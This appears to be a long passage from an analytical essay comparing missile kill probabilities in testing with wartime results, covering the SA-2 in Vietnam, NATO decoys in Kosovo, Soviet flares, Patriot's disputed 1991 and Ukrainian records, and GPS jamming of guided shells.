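A target drone on a test range usually flies a steady course, because engineers want to know whether a missile works at all before they test its limits. Lieutenant General S. F. Vikhor, a deputy commander of the Soviet air-defence missile troops, wrote in a secret 1967 article (translated in CIA, *Military Thought (USSR)*, 1973) that when an American aircraft dived towards the ground to escape an SA-2, the error in tracking it grew three to five times.

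The missiles and crews on a range are better too. Technicians check each missile before it flies, whereas the Sparrows that Ault's team studied had spent months at sea. Range crews know roughly when the target will come. In North Vietnam, according to Vikhor, American aircraft flew day and night just out of range, which kept the missile crews awake, and as a result they often failed to get ready in time to fire. The SA-2 was also hard to operate well. According to Kopp, an Australian defence analyst, its crew often had to track the target by hand while reading several displays at once, and to change frequency when they recognised jamming.

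Testers then decide which shots to count. Suppose a team launches 20 missiles. Twelve hit, three miss, three fail at launch, and two are spoiled by malfunctioning target drones. The hit rate is 60% over all launches, 67% without the two drone malfunctions, and 80% if the team also rules the three failed launches "no test". Both exclusions are defensible if the team only wants to know whether the guidance works. A planner deciding how many missiles to carry should count the failed launches, since some missiles will also fail at launch in war.

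Most range shots also meet no countermeasures, partly because realistic ones are expensive. An internal US Air Force committee concluded in January 1969 that "time, money, and testing compromises" might be major causes of unreliable weapons (Wolk 1970, *USAF Plans and Policies*). One remedy was to test the sensor, or seeker, alone. *A Review of the Management of Air Force Air-to-Air Missiles* (Moruzzi 1976) describes AIMVAL, a joint Air Force and Navy trial in which fighters carried the seekers of proposed new missiles through mock combat over instrumented ranges. The seekers met targets that turned hard, which drones seldom did, but the trial could not show whether a motor would light or a fuze would work.

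### Shots, engagements and claims

In November 1966 six SA-2 battalions fired 12 missiles at two American reconnaissance drones. The first battalion to fire destroyed both, and the others then fired eight more missiles at the falling wreckage. The kill probability was 17% per missile fired (2 in 12), 50% if we leave out the eight wasted missiles, and 100% per engagement, counting one engagement for each drone. Vikhor used the episode to argue for central control of the batteries, since each commander had chosen his own target.

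A missile's average success rate also depends on its targets. In 1972 the North Vietnamese fired 351 shoulder-launched SA-7s in 221 incidents and brought down 26 aircraft, a success rate of 7% per missile or 12% per incident. They needed 1.8 missiles for each helicopter, about ten for each slow aeroplane and 135 for the one F-4 they hit. If they had fired only at helicopters, the SA-7's success rate would have been above 50% per missile.

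Claims of aircraft shot down distort the figures more than either choice does. Vikhor credited the SA-2 with about 530 American aircraft by 1 September 1967, but the American count is 115 to 128 for a period that ran seven months longer. He also gave 1.25 missiles per aircraft shot down in the first ambushes, compared with almost 18 for 1965 in American records. He was writing for Soviet officers in a classified journal and had little reason to deceive them, so he probably passed on what the batteries had reported. The American figures are more reliable because an air force knows how many of its own aircraft it has lost.

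A wartime firing record can still be wrong about what caused a loss. Werrell attributes all 15 B-52s lost in December 1972 to missiles, but *Patterns and Predictability*, a study of the same raids, attributes one to a MiG-21.

### The SA-2 over North Vietnam, 1965 to 1972

The SA-2 shot down its first American aircraft of the war, an F-4, on 24 July 1965. One senior Pentagon official had dismissed the missiles as a Russian political gesture that the North Vietnamese would never use, according to RealClearHistory's *'Take It Down!' and Wild Weasels in Vietnam* (2021). When the Americans struck back, the battery had gone. The North Vietnamese had replaced it with dummy missiles surrounded by hidden guns, which shot down three or four of the attackers, depending on the account.

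| Period | Missiles fired per aircraft destroyed | Kill probability per shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | almost 18 | 5.6% |
| 1966 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 1967 | 57 | 1.8% |
| 1968, to the bombing halt of 1 April | 107 | 0.9% |
| April to October 1972 | 60 | 1.7% |
| December 1972 | 71 | 1.4% |

The first four figures are Werrell's, and the last two are calculated from his totals of 2,750 missiles for 46 aircraft and 1,285 for 18. Counts of launches vary. *US Aircraft Losses over Vietnam*, an anonymous post on a defence forum, agrees with Werrell about 1965 and 1968 but gives 63 missiles per aircraft for 1966 and 33 for 1967. The overall fall is therefore more certain than the year-by-year figures.

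Pilots first learned to evade the SA-2 without any new equipment. The missile was as long as a telephone pole and left a trail of smoke, so on a clear day an alert pilot could see it coming. He dived towards it, waited until it turned to follow him, and then pulled up as hard as he could. This worked because a missile flying four times as fast as an aircraft needs sixteen times the sideways acceleration to follow the same curve, and the SA-2 was designed to hit bombers that flew high and straight. Pilots needed time to evade, so commanders told crews to keep well clear of any cloud that might hide a launch. Receivers that detected the SA-2's radar soon gave earlier warning. Vikhor found that in 70 to 80% of cases American pilots began to evade within two to eight seconds of the signal.

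Next, from January 1967, Air Force fighters carried jamming pods under the aircraft and flew in formation so that the pods' signals overlapped. The noise kept the radar from measuring each aircraft's distance. North Vietnamese crews learned to fire along the direction of the noise, but without the distance their shots were much less accurate. The pods also let the fighters fly above 10,000 feet, out of reach of the lighter guns.

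The Navy did not adopt these pods, so its losses in 1967 can be compared with the Air Force's. Over the first nine months, the Air Force lost five aircraft with pods in the heavily defended area around Hanoi and Haiphong, and the Navy lost about 20. Missiles caused about 16% of the Air Force's losses there, down from half the year before, but still caused half of the Navy's. The two services flew different routes, and these figures don't account for the number of sorties. Even so, the fall in the share of Air Force losses caused by missiles is hard to explain without the pods, since both services faced the same batteries.

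North Vietnamese crews learned to deal with the Shrike. Vikhor advised them to swing the radar's antenna smoothly away over two or three seconds and then stop transmitting, while the Shrike was still at least twelve seconds from impact. The missile would follow the last direction of the beam and miss. He claimed that Shrikes had hit only the crews who ignored this advice. He also recognized that a battery that had switched off could not guide its own missiles, so the bombers got through even when the Shrike missed.

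Countermeasures were not the only cause of the decline from 5.6% to 0.9%. North Vietnam had one missile battalion in 1965 and at least 35 in 1968, and the number of missiles fired each month rose about ninefold by 1967. New crews probably shot worse than the selected crews of the first ambushes. Vikhor reported that the missiles were about half as effective against massed raids, in which four or five aircraft arrived each minute and most battalions fired without preparing their data. HistoryNet reports that 45% of SA-2 launches failed, but that would lower the score in every year, so it cannot explain the decline. Inexperience and massed raids must therefore account for some of the decline, but the records do not show how much.

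After the bombing halt, the Americans returned in force in 1972 with far more chaff, which they laid in long corridors for the bombers to fly through. The American air commander counted seven aircraft destroyed by missiles, only one of which had been inside a corridor. Yet the SA-2 did slightly better than in 1968. The North Vietnamese had adapted too. In December they guided missiles with a gun-aiming radar that American aircraft could neither detect nor jam, and they switched on guidance only for the last five to ten seconds of flight.

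They also took advantage of the bombers' routine. For three nights the B-52s came in on the same heading and made the same turn after bombing, and the batteries fired salvoes at the turning point. The turn also tilted the bombers' jammers away from the radars below. On the third night the wind blew the chaff aside, so only four of the 27 groups of bombers had chaff cover when they released their bombs. The Air Force lost nine B-52s in those three nights. Planners then varied the times, heights and headings and laid the chaff as a wide blanket, which raised the share of bombers under cover from 15% to 85%. The Air Force lost six more B-52s in about 420 sorties over the remaining eight nights. The loss rate fell from roughly 3% to 1.4%, although by the end the defenders had also run out of missiles.

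The same raids give the best wartime estimate of how much jammers helped. The Air Force sent two models of B-52 against the same batteries. The older D models had improved jammers, but only half of the newer G models did. About 3% of the missiles fired at Ds hit, compared with about 10% of those fired at Gs. The Gs did most of their flying over Hanoi on the three worst nights, which exaggerates the gap. But on those nights alone, the Air Force lost 4.9% of G sorties and 1.6% of D sorties, still a threefold difference. It then stopped sending Gs to Hanoi for several nights.

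### Kosovo, 1999

NATO fired 743 HARMs at Serbia's radars during its 78-day bombing campaign in 1999 and did very little damage. Kopp estimates that this was about a third of the number of HARMs that had crippled Iraq's much larger air defences in 1991. Serbian crews moved often, hid their equipment and transmitted as briefly as they could. The table leaves HARM's kill probability blank because nobody has a reliable count of the radars it destroyed, and because pilots fired many HARMs to keep radars silent, so a shot that hit nothing could still have protected a bomber.

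Radar silence also limited what the Serbians could shoot down. Their batteries downed only two NATO aircraft, an F-117 stealth bomber and an F-16, and the same battery hit both. Its commander, Zoltan Dani, had drilled his crew on a simulator for weeks before the war and moved the battery as often as he could.

The Yugoslav army in Kosovo used a different countermeasure: dummy tanks and guns, some built out of logs and old truck wheels. Pilots above 15,000 feet could seldom tell them from real ones. At the end of the war NATO claimed to have destroyed about 120 tanks. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that a US Air Force team, after searching the sites on foot and from the air, had found 14 destroyed tanks, and evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes on vehicles and guns that pilots had counted as successful.

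NATO disputed that reading. In a September 1999 review based on cockpit video and other sources as well as wrecks, it stood by its figure of 93 tanks hit, and its officers pointed out that the Serbians had had time to tow wrecks away. Fourteen is therefore a minimum, and the true figure probably lies between the two counts. A successful decoy raises the number of kills pilots report, because they count the wooden tank as a real one, and only an inspection on the ground can correct the error.

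### An American missile and Soviet flares

In all of these cases several things changed at once between the test and the war. One American trial changed only the countermeasure.

From the late 1970s, a secret US Air Force unit, the 4477th, flew Soviet fighters from an airfield near Tonopah, Nevada. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red Eagles Over Nevada* reports more than 15,000 sorties, most of them to give American pilots practice against Soviet aircraft. John Manclark, one of the unit's commanders, had 17 pilots and about 200 enlisted men, according to The National Interest's *Yes, U.S. Air Force Pilots Flew Russian MiG-23 Fighters (They Hated Them)*. He flew the MiG-21 more than 300 times.

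In 1987 the CIA gave the unit a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 attack aircraft that had come down in Afghanistan. Mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 within four hours. The unit then tested its flares against the AIM-9P, a Sidewinder designed to ignore flares. The missile ignored American flares and homed in on the aircraft, but it followed the Soviet ones. Manclark explained that "we had designed it to reject American flares" (from an article by the journalist Bill Sweetman, reproduced in Palmer (2012), *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron*). The Soviet flares were dirty, no two looked alike, and they differed from American ones in burning time, brightness and the way they separated from the aircraft.

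A simple heat-seeking missile can't tell a flare from an engine. *History of the Electro-Optical Guided Missiles* explains that its electronics measure how far a heat source lies from the centre of view and tilt a spinning mirror to follow it. To make the missile reject flares, designers have to add rules. A flare brightens much faster than an engine and quickly drops behind the aircraft, so the missile can discard any source that does these things. Each rule needs a threshold, such as how quickly a source must brighten to count as a flare. If engineers set the thresholds using the flares they have, the missile can mistake a foreign flare that burns differently for an engine.

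The flares only had to be unfamiliar to defeat the AIM-9P. The Soviets had not designed them to beat it, and no opponent was studying the missile. The unit used the same missile, in peacetime, with and without the foreign flares, which rules out tired crews, rough handling and hard turns as the reason for the difference. The documentation is weak because it consists of one officer's memory, published 25 years later without any count of trials. Other accounts online, including *Flying Soviet fighters back when* (2012), repeat the same article and add no second witness. Manclark said American copies of Soviet missile systems had the same flaw, since the real equipment turned out to be different each time the unit obtained it.

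Americans could more easily test their own flares against Soviet missiles. The standard Soviet heat-seeking missile, the Atoll, was a close copy of the early Sidewinder, so engineers could simulate it accurately. *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL (AA-2)*, a secret American study, found that existing flares worked well against it, mainly by making it miss by a wide margin, and that manoeuvring gave limited protection. By 1974 the Air Force was testing flares against real Atolls at Eglin in Florida, according to a report by its Foreign Technology Division (FTD 1974).

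### The Syrian Su-22, 2017

On 18 June 2017 a US Navy F/A-18 fired an AIM-9X, the newest Sidewinder, at a Syrian Su-22 that had just bombed American-backed forces. The missile missed, and the pilot destroyed the aircraft with an AMRAAM. The Su-22 is a Soviet design of the 1960s, and the AIM-9X forms an image of its target, which should make it much harder to fool than the AIM-9P.

Commentators soon recalled Manclark's story and suggested that the Syrian pilot had released flares that the AIM-9X did not recognise. This is conjecture, and the evidence against it is also weak. In a flight-simulator forum thread, *AIM-9X Performance*, one contributor objected that the American pilots never mentioned flares when they described the fight at a naval aviators' convention, and that others blamed the miss on human error. A single miss would not be surprising anyway, since even at the 67% success rate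 the Sidewinder achieved in 1991, one shot in three fails.

### Better missiles or weaker opponents?

The Sparrow's kill rate per shot rose from 8% in the 1960s to 51% in 1991, and the Sidewinder's from 16% to 67%. Weaker opponents cannot explain all of the Sparrow's improvement, because by Ault's figures, hardware faults alone would have limited the Vietnam-era missile to about one kill in five shots. To reach 51%, the Sparrow's hardware had to become more than twice as reliable, and it probably did, since engineers had by then replaced the missile's vacuum tubes with solid-state electronics.

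The other changes also favoured the Americans. In 1991 radar aircraft told American pilots where the Iraqis were, so the Americans could often fire from long range at Iraqi pilots who had not seen them. Many of the Iraqis were trying to get away.

An unprepared opponent can greatly improve a missile's results, as the AIM-9B shows. *Freedom's Flying Snake*, a history of the Sidewinder, relates that the missile did well in its first combat, when Taiwanese pilots used it against Chinese MiG-17s in 1958. The Chinese pilots did not know that it existed. Seven years later, the same version hit with about 15% of shots over Vietnam. Argentine pilots in 1982 knew about the AIM-9L but could do little about it because they were flying at the limit of their fuel, most had no flares, and they had no receivers to warn them of an attack. The Hawk's 69% success rate per engagement in 1973 also came against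 attackers without jammers.

Kopp makes the argument about opponents most fully, for missiles fired from the ground. Syrian and Iraqi crews lost their batteries within hours in 1982 and 1991, while the North Vietnamese and Serbians kept similar Soviet equipment in action for months or years. He attributes the difference to training and to habits such as moving and staying silent. He had a case to make, since he was warning Western governments not to judge newer Russian and Chinese missiles by Iraq's defeat. The Syrians and Iraqis also faced better-planned attacks than the North Vietnamese did. But the 1999 war in Serbia supports him, because NATO had better anti-radar missiles and jammers than the 1991 coalition yet destroyed much less.

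The usual count for the AMRAAM is ten aircraft shot down with 17 missiles, or 59%. One of the ten was an American helicopter that an F-15 pilot shot down by mistake over northern Iraq in 1994. Several of the others were fleeing or had radars that did not work, and none of the ten is known to have jammed the missile. The 59% therefore measures how well the AMRAAM works against aircraft that do little to stop it, and no public record shows its success rate against a pilot with a good jammer.

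## Disputed combat scores: the Patriot interceptor in 1991 and in Ukraine

A kill probability is only as reliable as the evidence that each shot hit. For the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, that evidence was so thin in 1991 that estimates of its success against Iraqi missiles range from 96% of engagements to none. Patriot is one of the most automated weapons with a long combat record, and its computer can choose a target and fire without waiting for a person. Iraq defeated it by accident, and Russia has deliberately tried to defeat it in Ukraine.

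### How an automated interception works

Patriot entered service in 1982 as an anti-aircraft weapon. The US Army later adapted it to stop short-range ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel in about a minute and then coast to the target. New radar software let it track these missiles, and a later version, PAC-2, gave the interceptor a new fuze and heavier fragments. According to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999), a review by Sullivan, Fenstermacher and other members of an American Physical Society panel, a battery consists of a radar, a control station and eight launchers with four interceptors each.

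The Patriot's radar detects an incoming missile and repeatedly measures its position. Gravity and air resistance determine the path of a coasting missile, so the computer can predict where it will land. In 1991 Patriot batteries did not fire at missiles that were going to fall outside the area they defended. To intercept a missile, the computer calculates a meeting point, launches an interceptor, and steers it by radio. As the two missiles close, the interceptor picks up the radar's echo from the target and relays it to the ground, which makes the steering more accurate. The interceptor turns to meet the target almost head-on, and a small radar inside it sets off a warhead that throws out about 900 metal pellets.

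Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, reconstructed an engagement over Riyadh in which the first interceptor exploded 17 seconds after launch and about 12 seconds before the Iraqi missile hit the ground. The two missiles were closing at more than 3 km a second. The interceptor's pellets flew at no more than 2.5 km a second, so they could not catch a warhead that had already passed. The pellets were lethal only within about ten metres, a distance the missiles closed in three thousandths of a second.

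No person can time that explosion, and approving every launch is difficult when several missiles arrive together. Patriot therefore has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, which crews use mainly against ballistic missiles, the computer launches unless an operator stops it within a few seconds. This makes Patriot an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The crew still decides when to use automatic mode, which places to defend and whether the launchers are ready.

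Operators find it hard to use the veto well because they see the same radar tracks that the computer is acting on. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service report, lists two unexplained problems from the 1991 war: batteries launched automatically at false targets, and sometimes failed to launch when their operators wanted them to. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots classified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

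### Missiles that made their own decoys

According to Hildreth, the Army described PAC-2's tests against missiles before the 1991 war as completely successful. The Army had three PAC-2 interceptors when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and factories working around the clock raised the number to 480 by January 1991.

About 80 Iraqi missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia during the war. They were Al-Husseins, a version of the Soviet Scud, and most accounts call them Scuds. Iraqi engineers had doubled the Scud's range to 600 km by lengthening the fuel tanks and cutting the warhead from about 1,000 kg to 300 kg. The lighter nose made the missile less stable, and the longer range made it reenter the atmosphere faster. Most of them broke up on the way down.

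The warhead section then flew on, often in a corkscrew, with fuel tanks and scraps of the body behind it, so the interceptor faced many targets instead of one. Air resistance would eventually have separated them, since the warhead section took about 10 seconds to fall from 11 km and an empty tank took 25 to 50. But interceptors were arriving at about that height, before the pieces had moved far apart. The corkscrew also spoiled the prediction that the interceptor used to aim. In *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, Postol (1992) told Congress that a Patriot had apparently homed on a Scud's tanks instead of its warhead.

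Debris from Iraq's missiles acted as decoys and the missiles' spiralling acted as an evasive manoeuvre, though Iraq had designed neither effect. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, and the Army rewrote the software several times during the six-week war to cope with debris, spirals and false echoes. The failure came at first use and was partly foreseeable, because Iraq had fired nearly 200 missiles of this type at Iranian cities in 1988.

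The worst single failure had another cause. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the battery's control computer. A small error in how the computer handled time grew for as long as it ran. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing the loss of accuracy.

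### From 96% to 9%

On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon's factory, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) quoted the line when the claim was already being discredited. The Army's own estimate of the success rate fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% that May and 59% in April 1992. All percentages in the table are per engagement.

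| Estimate | What counted as success | Share of engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Army, March 1991 | "Interception" | 96% (45 of 47) |
| Army, April 1992 | Warhead destroyed or made a dud, or Scud diverted | 59% (26 of 44) |
| Army, April 1992 | Warhead destroyed or made a dud | 50% (22 of 44) |
| Army, April 1992 | The same, with "high confidence" | 25% (11 of 44) |
| GAO, September 1992 | The same, with strong evidence | 9% (4 of 44) |
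| Israeli officials, for Israel only | Successful interception | at most 1 of about 16 |
| Lewis and Postol, 1993 and later | Warhead kill visible on video | 0 of 27 to 29 |

The Army fired 158 Patriots, so its 22 claimed warhead kills come to 14% per shot, even though they are half of all engagements.

According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), an "interception" at first meant only that the fuze had gone off within lethal range of a Scud. But the Patriot programme's chief engineer told the GAO that the system would record a kill even if the fuze went off at up to six times the distance needed for one. The crews were counting explosions, as German submarine crews had done with the T5 torpedo. There were few better records because the Army had kept data recorders off most batteries, fearing they would cause malfunctions.

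The Army relied heavily on the absence of reported ground damage to decide whether a warhead had been destroyed. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer examined about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, when workers had often filled in the craters. Some warheads may have exploded unseen in the desert, and others may have been duds that Patriot had not disabled. One dud fell in Israel before any Patriots were there. Hildreth also found that the Army assumed Patriots would normally destroy Scuds because they had done so in tests. The combat score therefore depended partly on the test results and could not serve as an independent check on them.

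GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it, in 9% of engagements. In another 16% it found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close. Slate and others have repeated the 9% as the share of Scuds that Patriot destroyed, but it is the share of engagements in which the Army could strongly support a kill, and the real number of kills could be higher or lower.

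### What the television pictures could show

George Lewis and Theodore Postol of MIT studied film that news crews had shot, often from hotel roofs. A television camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud at the height of most interceptions moved about 70 metres between frames. The film therefore cannot show whether an interceptor hit or narrowly missed, but it can show a miss of several hundred metres.

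For each attempt, they measured the on-screen distance between the Scud and the centre of the explosion in the first frame that showed the explosion. They expressed this in units of the distance the Scud moved from one frame to the next, and counted anything above about three units as a clear miss. In the first attempt of the Riyadh engagement, the distance was nine units, or roughly 630 metres if the interceptor exploded near the Scud's path. The camera angle usually shrinks both distances alike, so it does not distort the comparison.

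Sullivan and colleagues tabulated Lewis and Postol's results, in which 24 of 32 attempts to intercept 17 Scuds were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball hid the Scud, so Lewis and Postol tracked whatever came out of it and looked for a flash on the ground. They also scored 12 engagements that the film showed only in part. Altogether they counted 28 failed engagements, no kills, and one Scud that may have been outside the defended area.

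The Army replied that hand-held cameras could not capture such a fast event. A study it commissioned from the White Sands test range supported this, but Sullivan's panel called the study cursory. The physicist Peter Zimmerman raised stronger objections. He argued that the flashes might be burning fuel and that the bright leading object might be a piece of the missile's body. The panel answered that the object fell as fast as a warhead should and much faster than an empty tank would. Nine Scuds filmed all the way down each made a flash, while one that the Army had recovered as a dud made none.

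Zimmerman and two Raytheon engineers argued in *Response to Science & Global Security Article 219* that the scoring rules made a finding of total failure almost certain. Their criticism has some merit. Lewis and Postol scored that dud as a failure because they doubted that a Patriot had caused it, and they also gave a failing score to a warhead that a Patriot had visibly damaged but not broken up.

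The Army's 59% success rate is still hard to reconcile with the films. If we keep only the engagements with a ground flash or heavy damage, 19 failures remain, but the Army's score allows only 18 in the whole war. Both can be right only if the 19 include both Scuds that the Army said Patriot had knocked off course, and if all but one of the other 25 engagements succeeded. Panel member O'Dean Judd doubted that the bright object was always the warhead, but he accepted the general conclusion. In 1994 the Physical Society offered to compare the films with the Army's classified data, and the Pentagon declined. The evidence fits a handful of kills at most, or about one engagement in ten.

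### Ukraine, 2023 to 2025

Ukraine received its first Patriots in April 2023. On 4 May one of them shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that Russia had advertised as impossible to intercept. Twelve days later Ukraine said it had shot down six more in one night, which Russia denied. Some of Ukraine's batteries fire the newer PAC-3 interceptor, which has its own radar for the final approach and destroys the target by colliding with it.

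Two years later, in May 2025, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that Russian missiles which manoeuvre in flight made it harder for Patriot's software to calculate an interception point, and that some now released radar decoys, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ*. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who reports to Congress on American support for Ukraine, wrote in the report for April to June that Ukrainian forces were struggling to use Patriot consistently against missiles that could change course, according to a passage quoted in TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*.

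In October the Financial Times reported that Russia had modified both the Kinzhal and the ground-launched Iskander-M. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (2025), the modified missiles fly a normal path until they near the target, then dive steeply or swerve.

A late swerve works because the interceptor is flying towards the target's predicted position. A missile that accelerates sideways at 10 g, an invented but plausible figure, is about 50 metres from its predicted position after one second and about 200 metres after two. The interceptor must cover the same distance in the time left, and a PAC-3 must hit the target directly.

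The figures behind the Financial Times story came from Ukrainian air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group. As Firstpost relates, Ukraine intercepted 37% of Russia's ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6% in September. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that publishes a monthly count, gives 44% for August, so even the starting point is uncertain. Neither figure is a kill probability. They are shares of the missiles Russia launched, including any that no battery could reach or had interceptors to spare for:

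interception rate = share of missiles engaged × kill probability per engagement

If Ukraine engaged half of the missiles in August and stopped 74% of those, its overall interception rate was 37%. That rate would fall to 6% if the kill probability per engagement dropped to 12%, or if the kill probability stayed at 74% and Ukraine engaged only 8% of the missiles.

Interceptor shortages are a serious rival explanation. American deliveries had slowed, as Kyiv Post noted, and a crew short of interceptors may fire one instead of two, or hold fire to save them for a more important target. Larger salvos are a less likely cause because Russia launched fewer ballistic missiles in September than in August, although it could have concentrated them in fewer raids.

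The timing of the manoeuvres also doesn't fully match the drop in interceptions. Ihnat described the problem in May, yet on 9 July Ukraine stopped or suppressed seven of 13 missiles, and its monthly interception rate rose over the summer before collapsing. Either Russia changed its missiles again in late summer or something else drove part of the fall. RUSI judged the causes unclear. The manoeuvre is probably real, since Ukrainian and American officials both reported it and the mechanism is sound, but the monthly rates are not enough to determine how much of the drop it explains.

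### Accident and design

Iraq's missiles broke up for mechanical reasons, and they broke up the same way whatever the Americans did. Engineers rewriting Patriot's software were therefore working on a fixed problem, and trials against a missile that broke up in flight would have exposed it before the war. Accidental countermeasures like this threaten any automated weapon tested against targets that behave more predictably than the enemy's equipment.

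More realistic test targets would have helped less against what Russia reportedly did. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* points out that Patriot's algorithms are tuned to particular weapons, and Russia seems to have changed how its missiles behave when the computer has the least time to respond. A trial against the Iskander of 2023 would have given an accurate score that later went out of date. If Patriot's software is updated to handle the change, Russia can alter the flight path again.

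In both wars, engagements were too fast for crews to correct the computer's mistakes as they happened. People could act only between engagements, by changing the software, moving the battery or ordering it to hold fire. Until they did, every battery with the same software was liable to repeat the error, and extra interceptors helped less than they would have if each shot had failed independently. Crews in 1991 fired more than three Patriots per Scud on average, yet the films suggest that almost none of those engagements succeeded. Either each shot had a very small chance of a kill, or the shots were failing together, as they do when one decoy draws off every missile.

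## Battlefield reports from Ukraine: satellite-guided shells, bombs and rockets

Satellite-guided weapons can fail together, much as Patriots running the same software can, because every shell, bomb and rocket in an area relies on the same faint satellite signals. The United States sent Ukraine several such weapons, and Russia began jamming them. Most public information about the results comes from leaked documents and unnamed officials, so the record is much thinner than the archives of 1940 or the Ault Report. Some of the figures have dates, though, so they can show whether a weapon failed at first use or became less effective over time.

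### How satellites guide a weapon

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect, but it isn't, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to correct the clock error. The crew loads the target's coordinates before firing, and the weapon moves its fins to steer from its estimated position to those coordinates.

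The satellite signal travels about 20,200 km and reaches the ground with roughly two ten-millionths of a billionth of a watt. In RUSI's article on the JDAM bomb kit, the electronic warfare specialist Thomas Withington compares this with the R-330Zh Zhitel, a Russian army jammer that reportedly transmits at 10 kilowatts and has a range of 30 km. By his rough estimate, the jammer's signal at 30 km is still 71 to 74 decibels stronger than the satellite's, or about 13 to 25 million times as strong. At 3 km it would be a hundred times stronger again, because power falls with the square of the distance. Hills or a poorly aimed antenna would reduce these figures. A receiver can detect a satellite signal through considerable noise because the signal's pattern is known in advance, but not through noise millions of times stronger unless it has other protection.

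Spoofing can do more damage than jamming because a spoofed receiver gives no warning that anything is wrong. A jammed receiver can detect that it has lost the satellites, and the weapon can fall back on another method of guidance. Satellite signals travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error can send a weapon far off course.

### Encryption, antennas and inertial backup

American military receivers can use an encrypted signal and ignore anything without the right code, which stops simple spoofing, but a jammer can still drown out the genuine signal. Withington's source told him that an opponent could also record the encrypted signal and rebroadcast it more strongly, though he described this as a possibility and not as something Russia was known to do. The newest military signal is about eight times harder to jam than the civilian one, according to Dana Goward, the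 head of an American foundation that promotes reliable navigation, quoted in The Economist's *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023). Because power falls with the square of the distance, this cuts a jammer's range by a factor of about 2.8. A range of 30 km, for example, would shrink to about 11 km, which is still enough to protect a headquarters or a bridge.

Directional receivers, which ignore signals from the jammer's side, use an antenna with several small elements. A signal from one side reaches some elements slightly before the others, and the receiver shifts and combines their outputs to cancel the jamming. Two elements can cancel jamming from one direction, and each additional element can cancel one more direction. Designers prefer to space the elements about half a wavelength apart, or 9.5 cm for the main satellite frequency, which leaves little room on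 a shell 15.5 cm wide.

If its other defences against jamming fail, the weapon relies on inertial navigation, which nobody can jam by radio. Sensors in the weapon measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer works out how far the weapon has moved from its last known position. Small errors add up over time. According to US Air Force figures quoted by Kyiv Post, half of JDAM bombs land within 5 metres of the target with satellite guidance, and within 30 metres without it, for flights of up to 100 seconds that start from an accurate position supplied by the aircraft.

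How much this matters depends on the target. If the misses scatter evenly around it in the usual bell-shaped pattern, then:

share landing within a given distance = 1 − 0.5^((distance ÷ radius that contains half the bombs)²)

| Bomb must land within | With satellite guidance | With inertial guidance only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 50% | 2% |
| 10 m | 94% | 7% |
| 20 m | almost 100% | 27% |
| 30 m | almost 100% | 50% |
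| 60 m | almost 100% | 94% |

Jamming can therefore make a weapon nearly useless against a dug-in gun but barely reduce its effectiveness against a supply depot. A hit rate that combines targets of different sizes will change when the mix of targets changes, even if the jamming stays the same.

### Excalibur

US forces first used Excalibur, a 155 mm shell that steers with fins, in Iraq in 2007 against insurgents who could not jam it, and budget documents confirmed in September 2022 that the Pentagon had sent some to Ukraine (Euromaidan Press, 2022). According to Forces News' *Excalibur*, the shell can land within six feet of a target 25 miles away, and in American tests one directly hit a truck at more than 40 miles.

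The Ukrainian military studied nearly 3,000 of these shells, fired from American M777 howitzers on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The Washington Post obtained the military's confidential assessments, and The New York Times saw one report and had another described to it. The share of shells that hit their targets fell from 55% in January to 7% in July and 6% in August, and the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. The researchers blamed Russian jamming.

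The published figures are not quite consistent. At a 55% hit rate, $300,000 per hit implies a price of $165,000 per shell. At that price, a 6% hit rate would cost $2.75 million per hit, while $1.9 million per hit would mean a hit rate of nearly 9%. Perhaps the researchers calculated the cost over a different period or set of shells. The hit rate fell sharply either way, but the 6% is only a rough figure.

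The researchers counted observed hits, and they warned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many of those went unobserved. If they counted unseen shells as misses, poor observation alone would lower the hit rate. For this to explain the whole fall, observers would have had to see every shell land in January and only about one in nine in August. That is an extreme assumption, and it does not explain why gunners stopped using the shell. Two artillery commanders told The New York Times that Ukraine had stopped using it, and one, from the 45th Brigade, said his unit had stopped because the shell was inaccurate.

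The average also changes when some crews stop firing. The study understates the decline if the units facing the worst jamming stopped first, because the remaining shells came from sectors with less jamming, but it overstates the decline if crews saved their last shells for small or distant targets.

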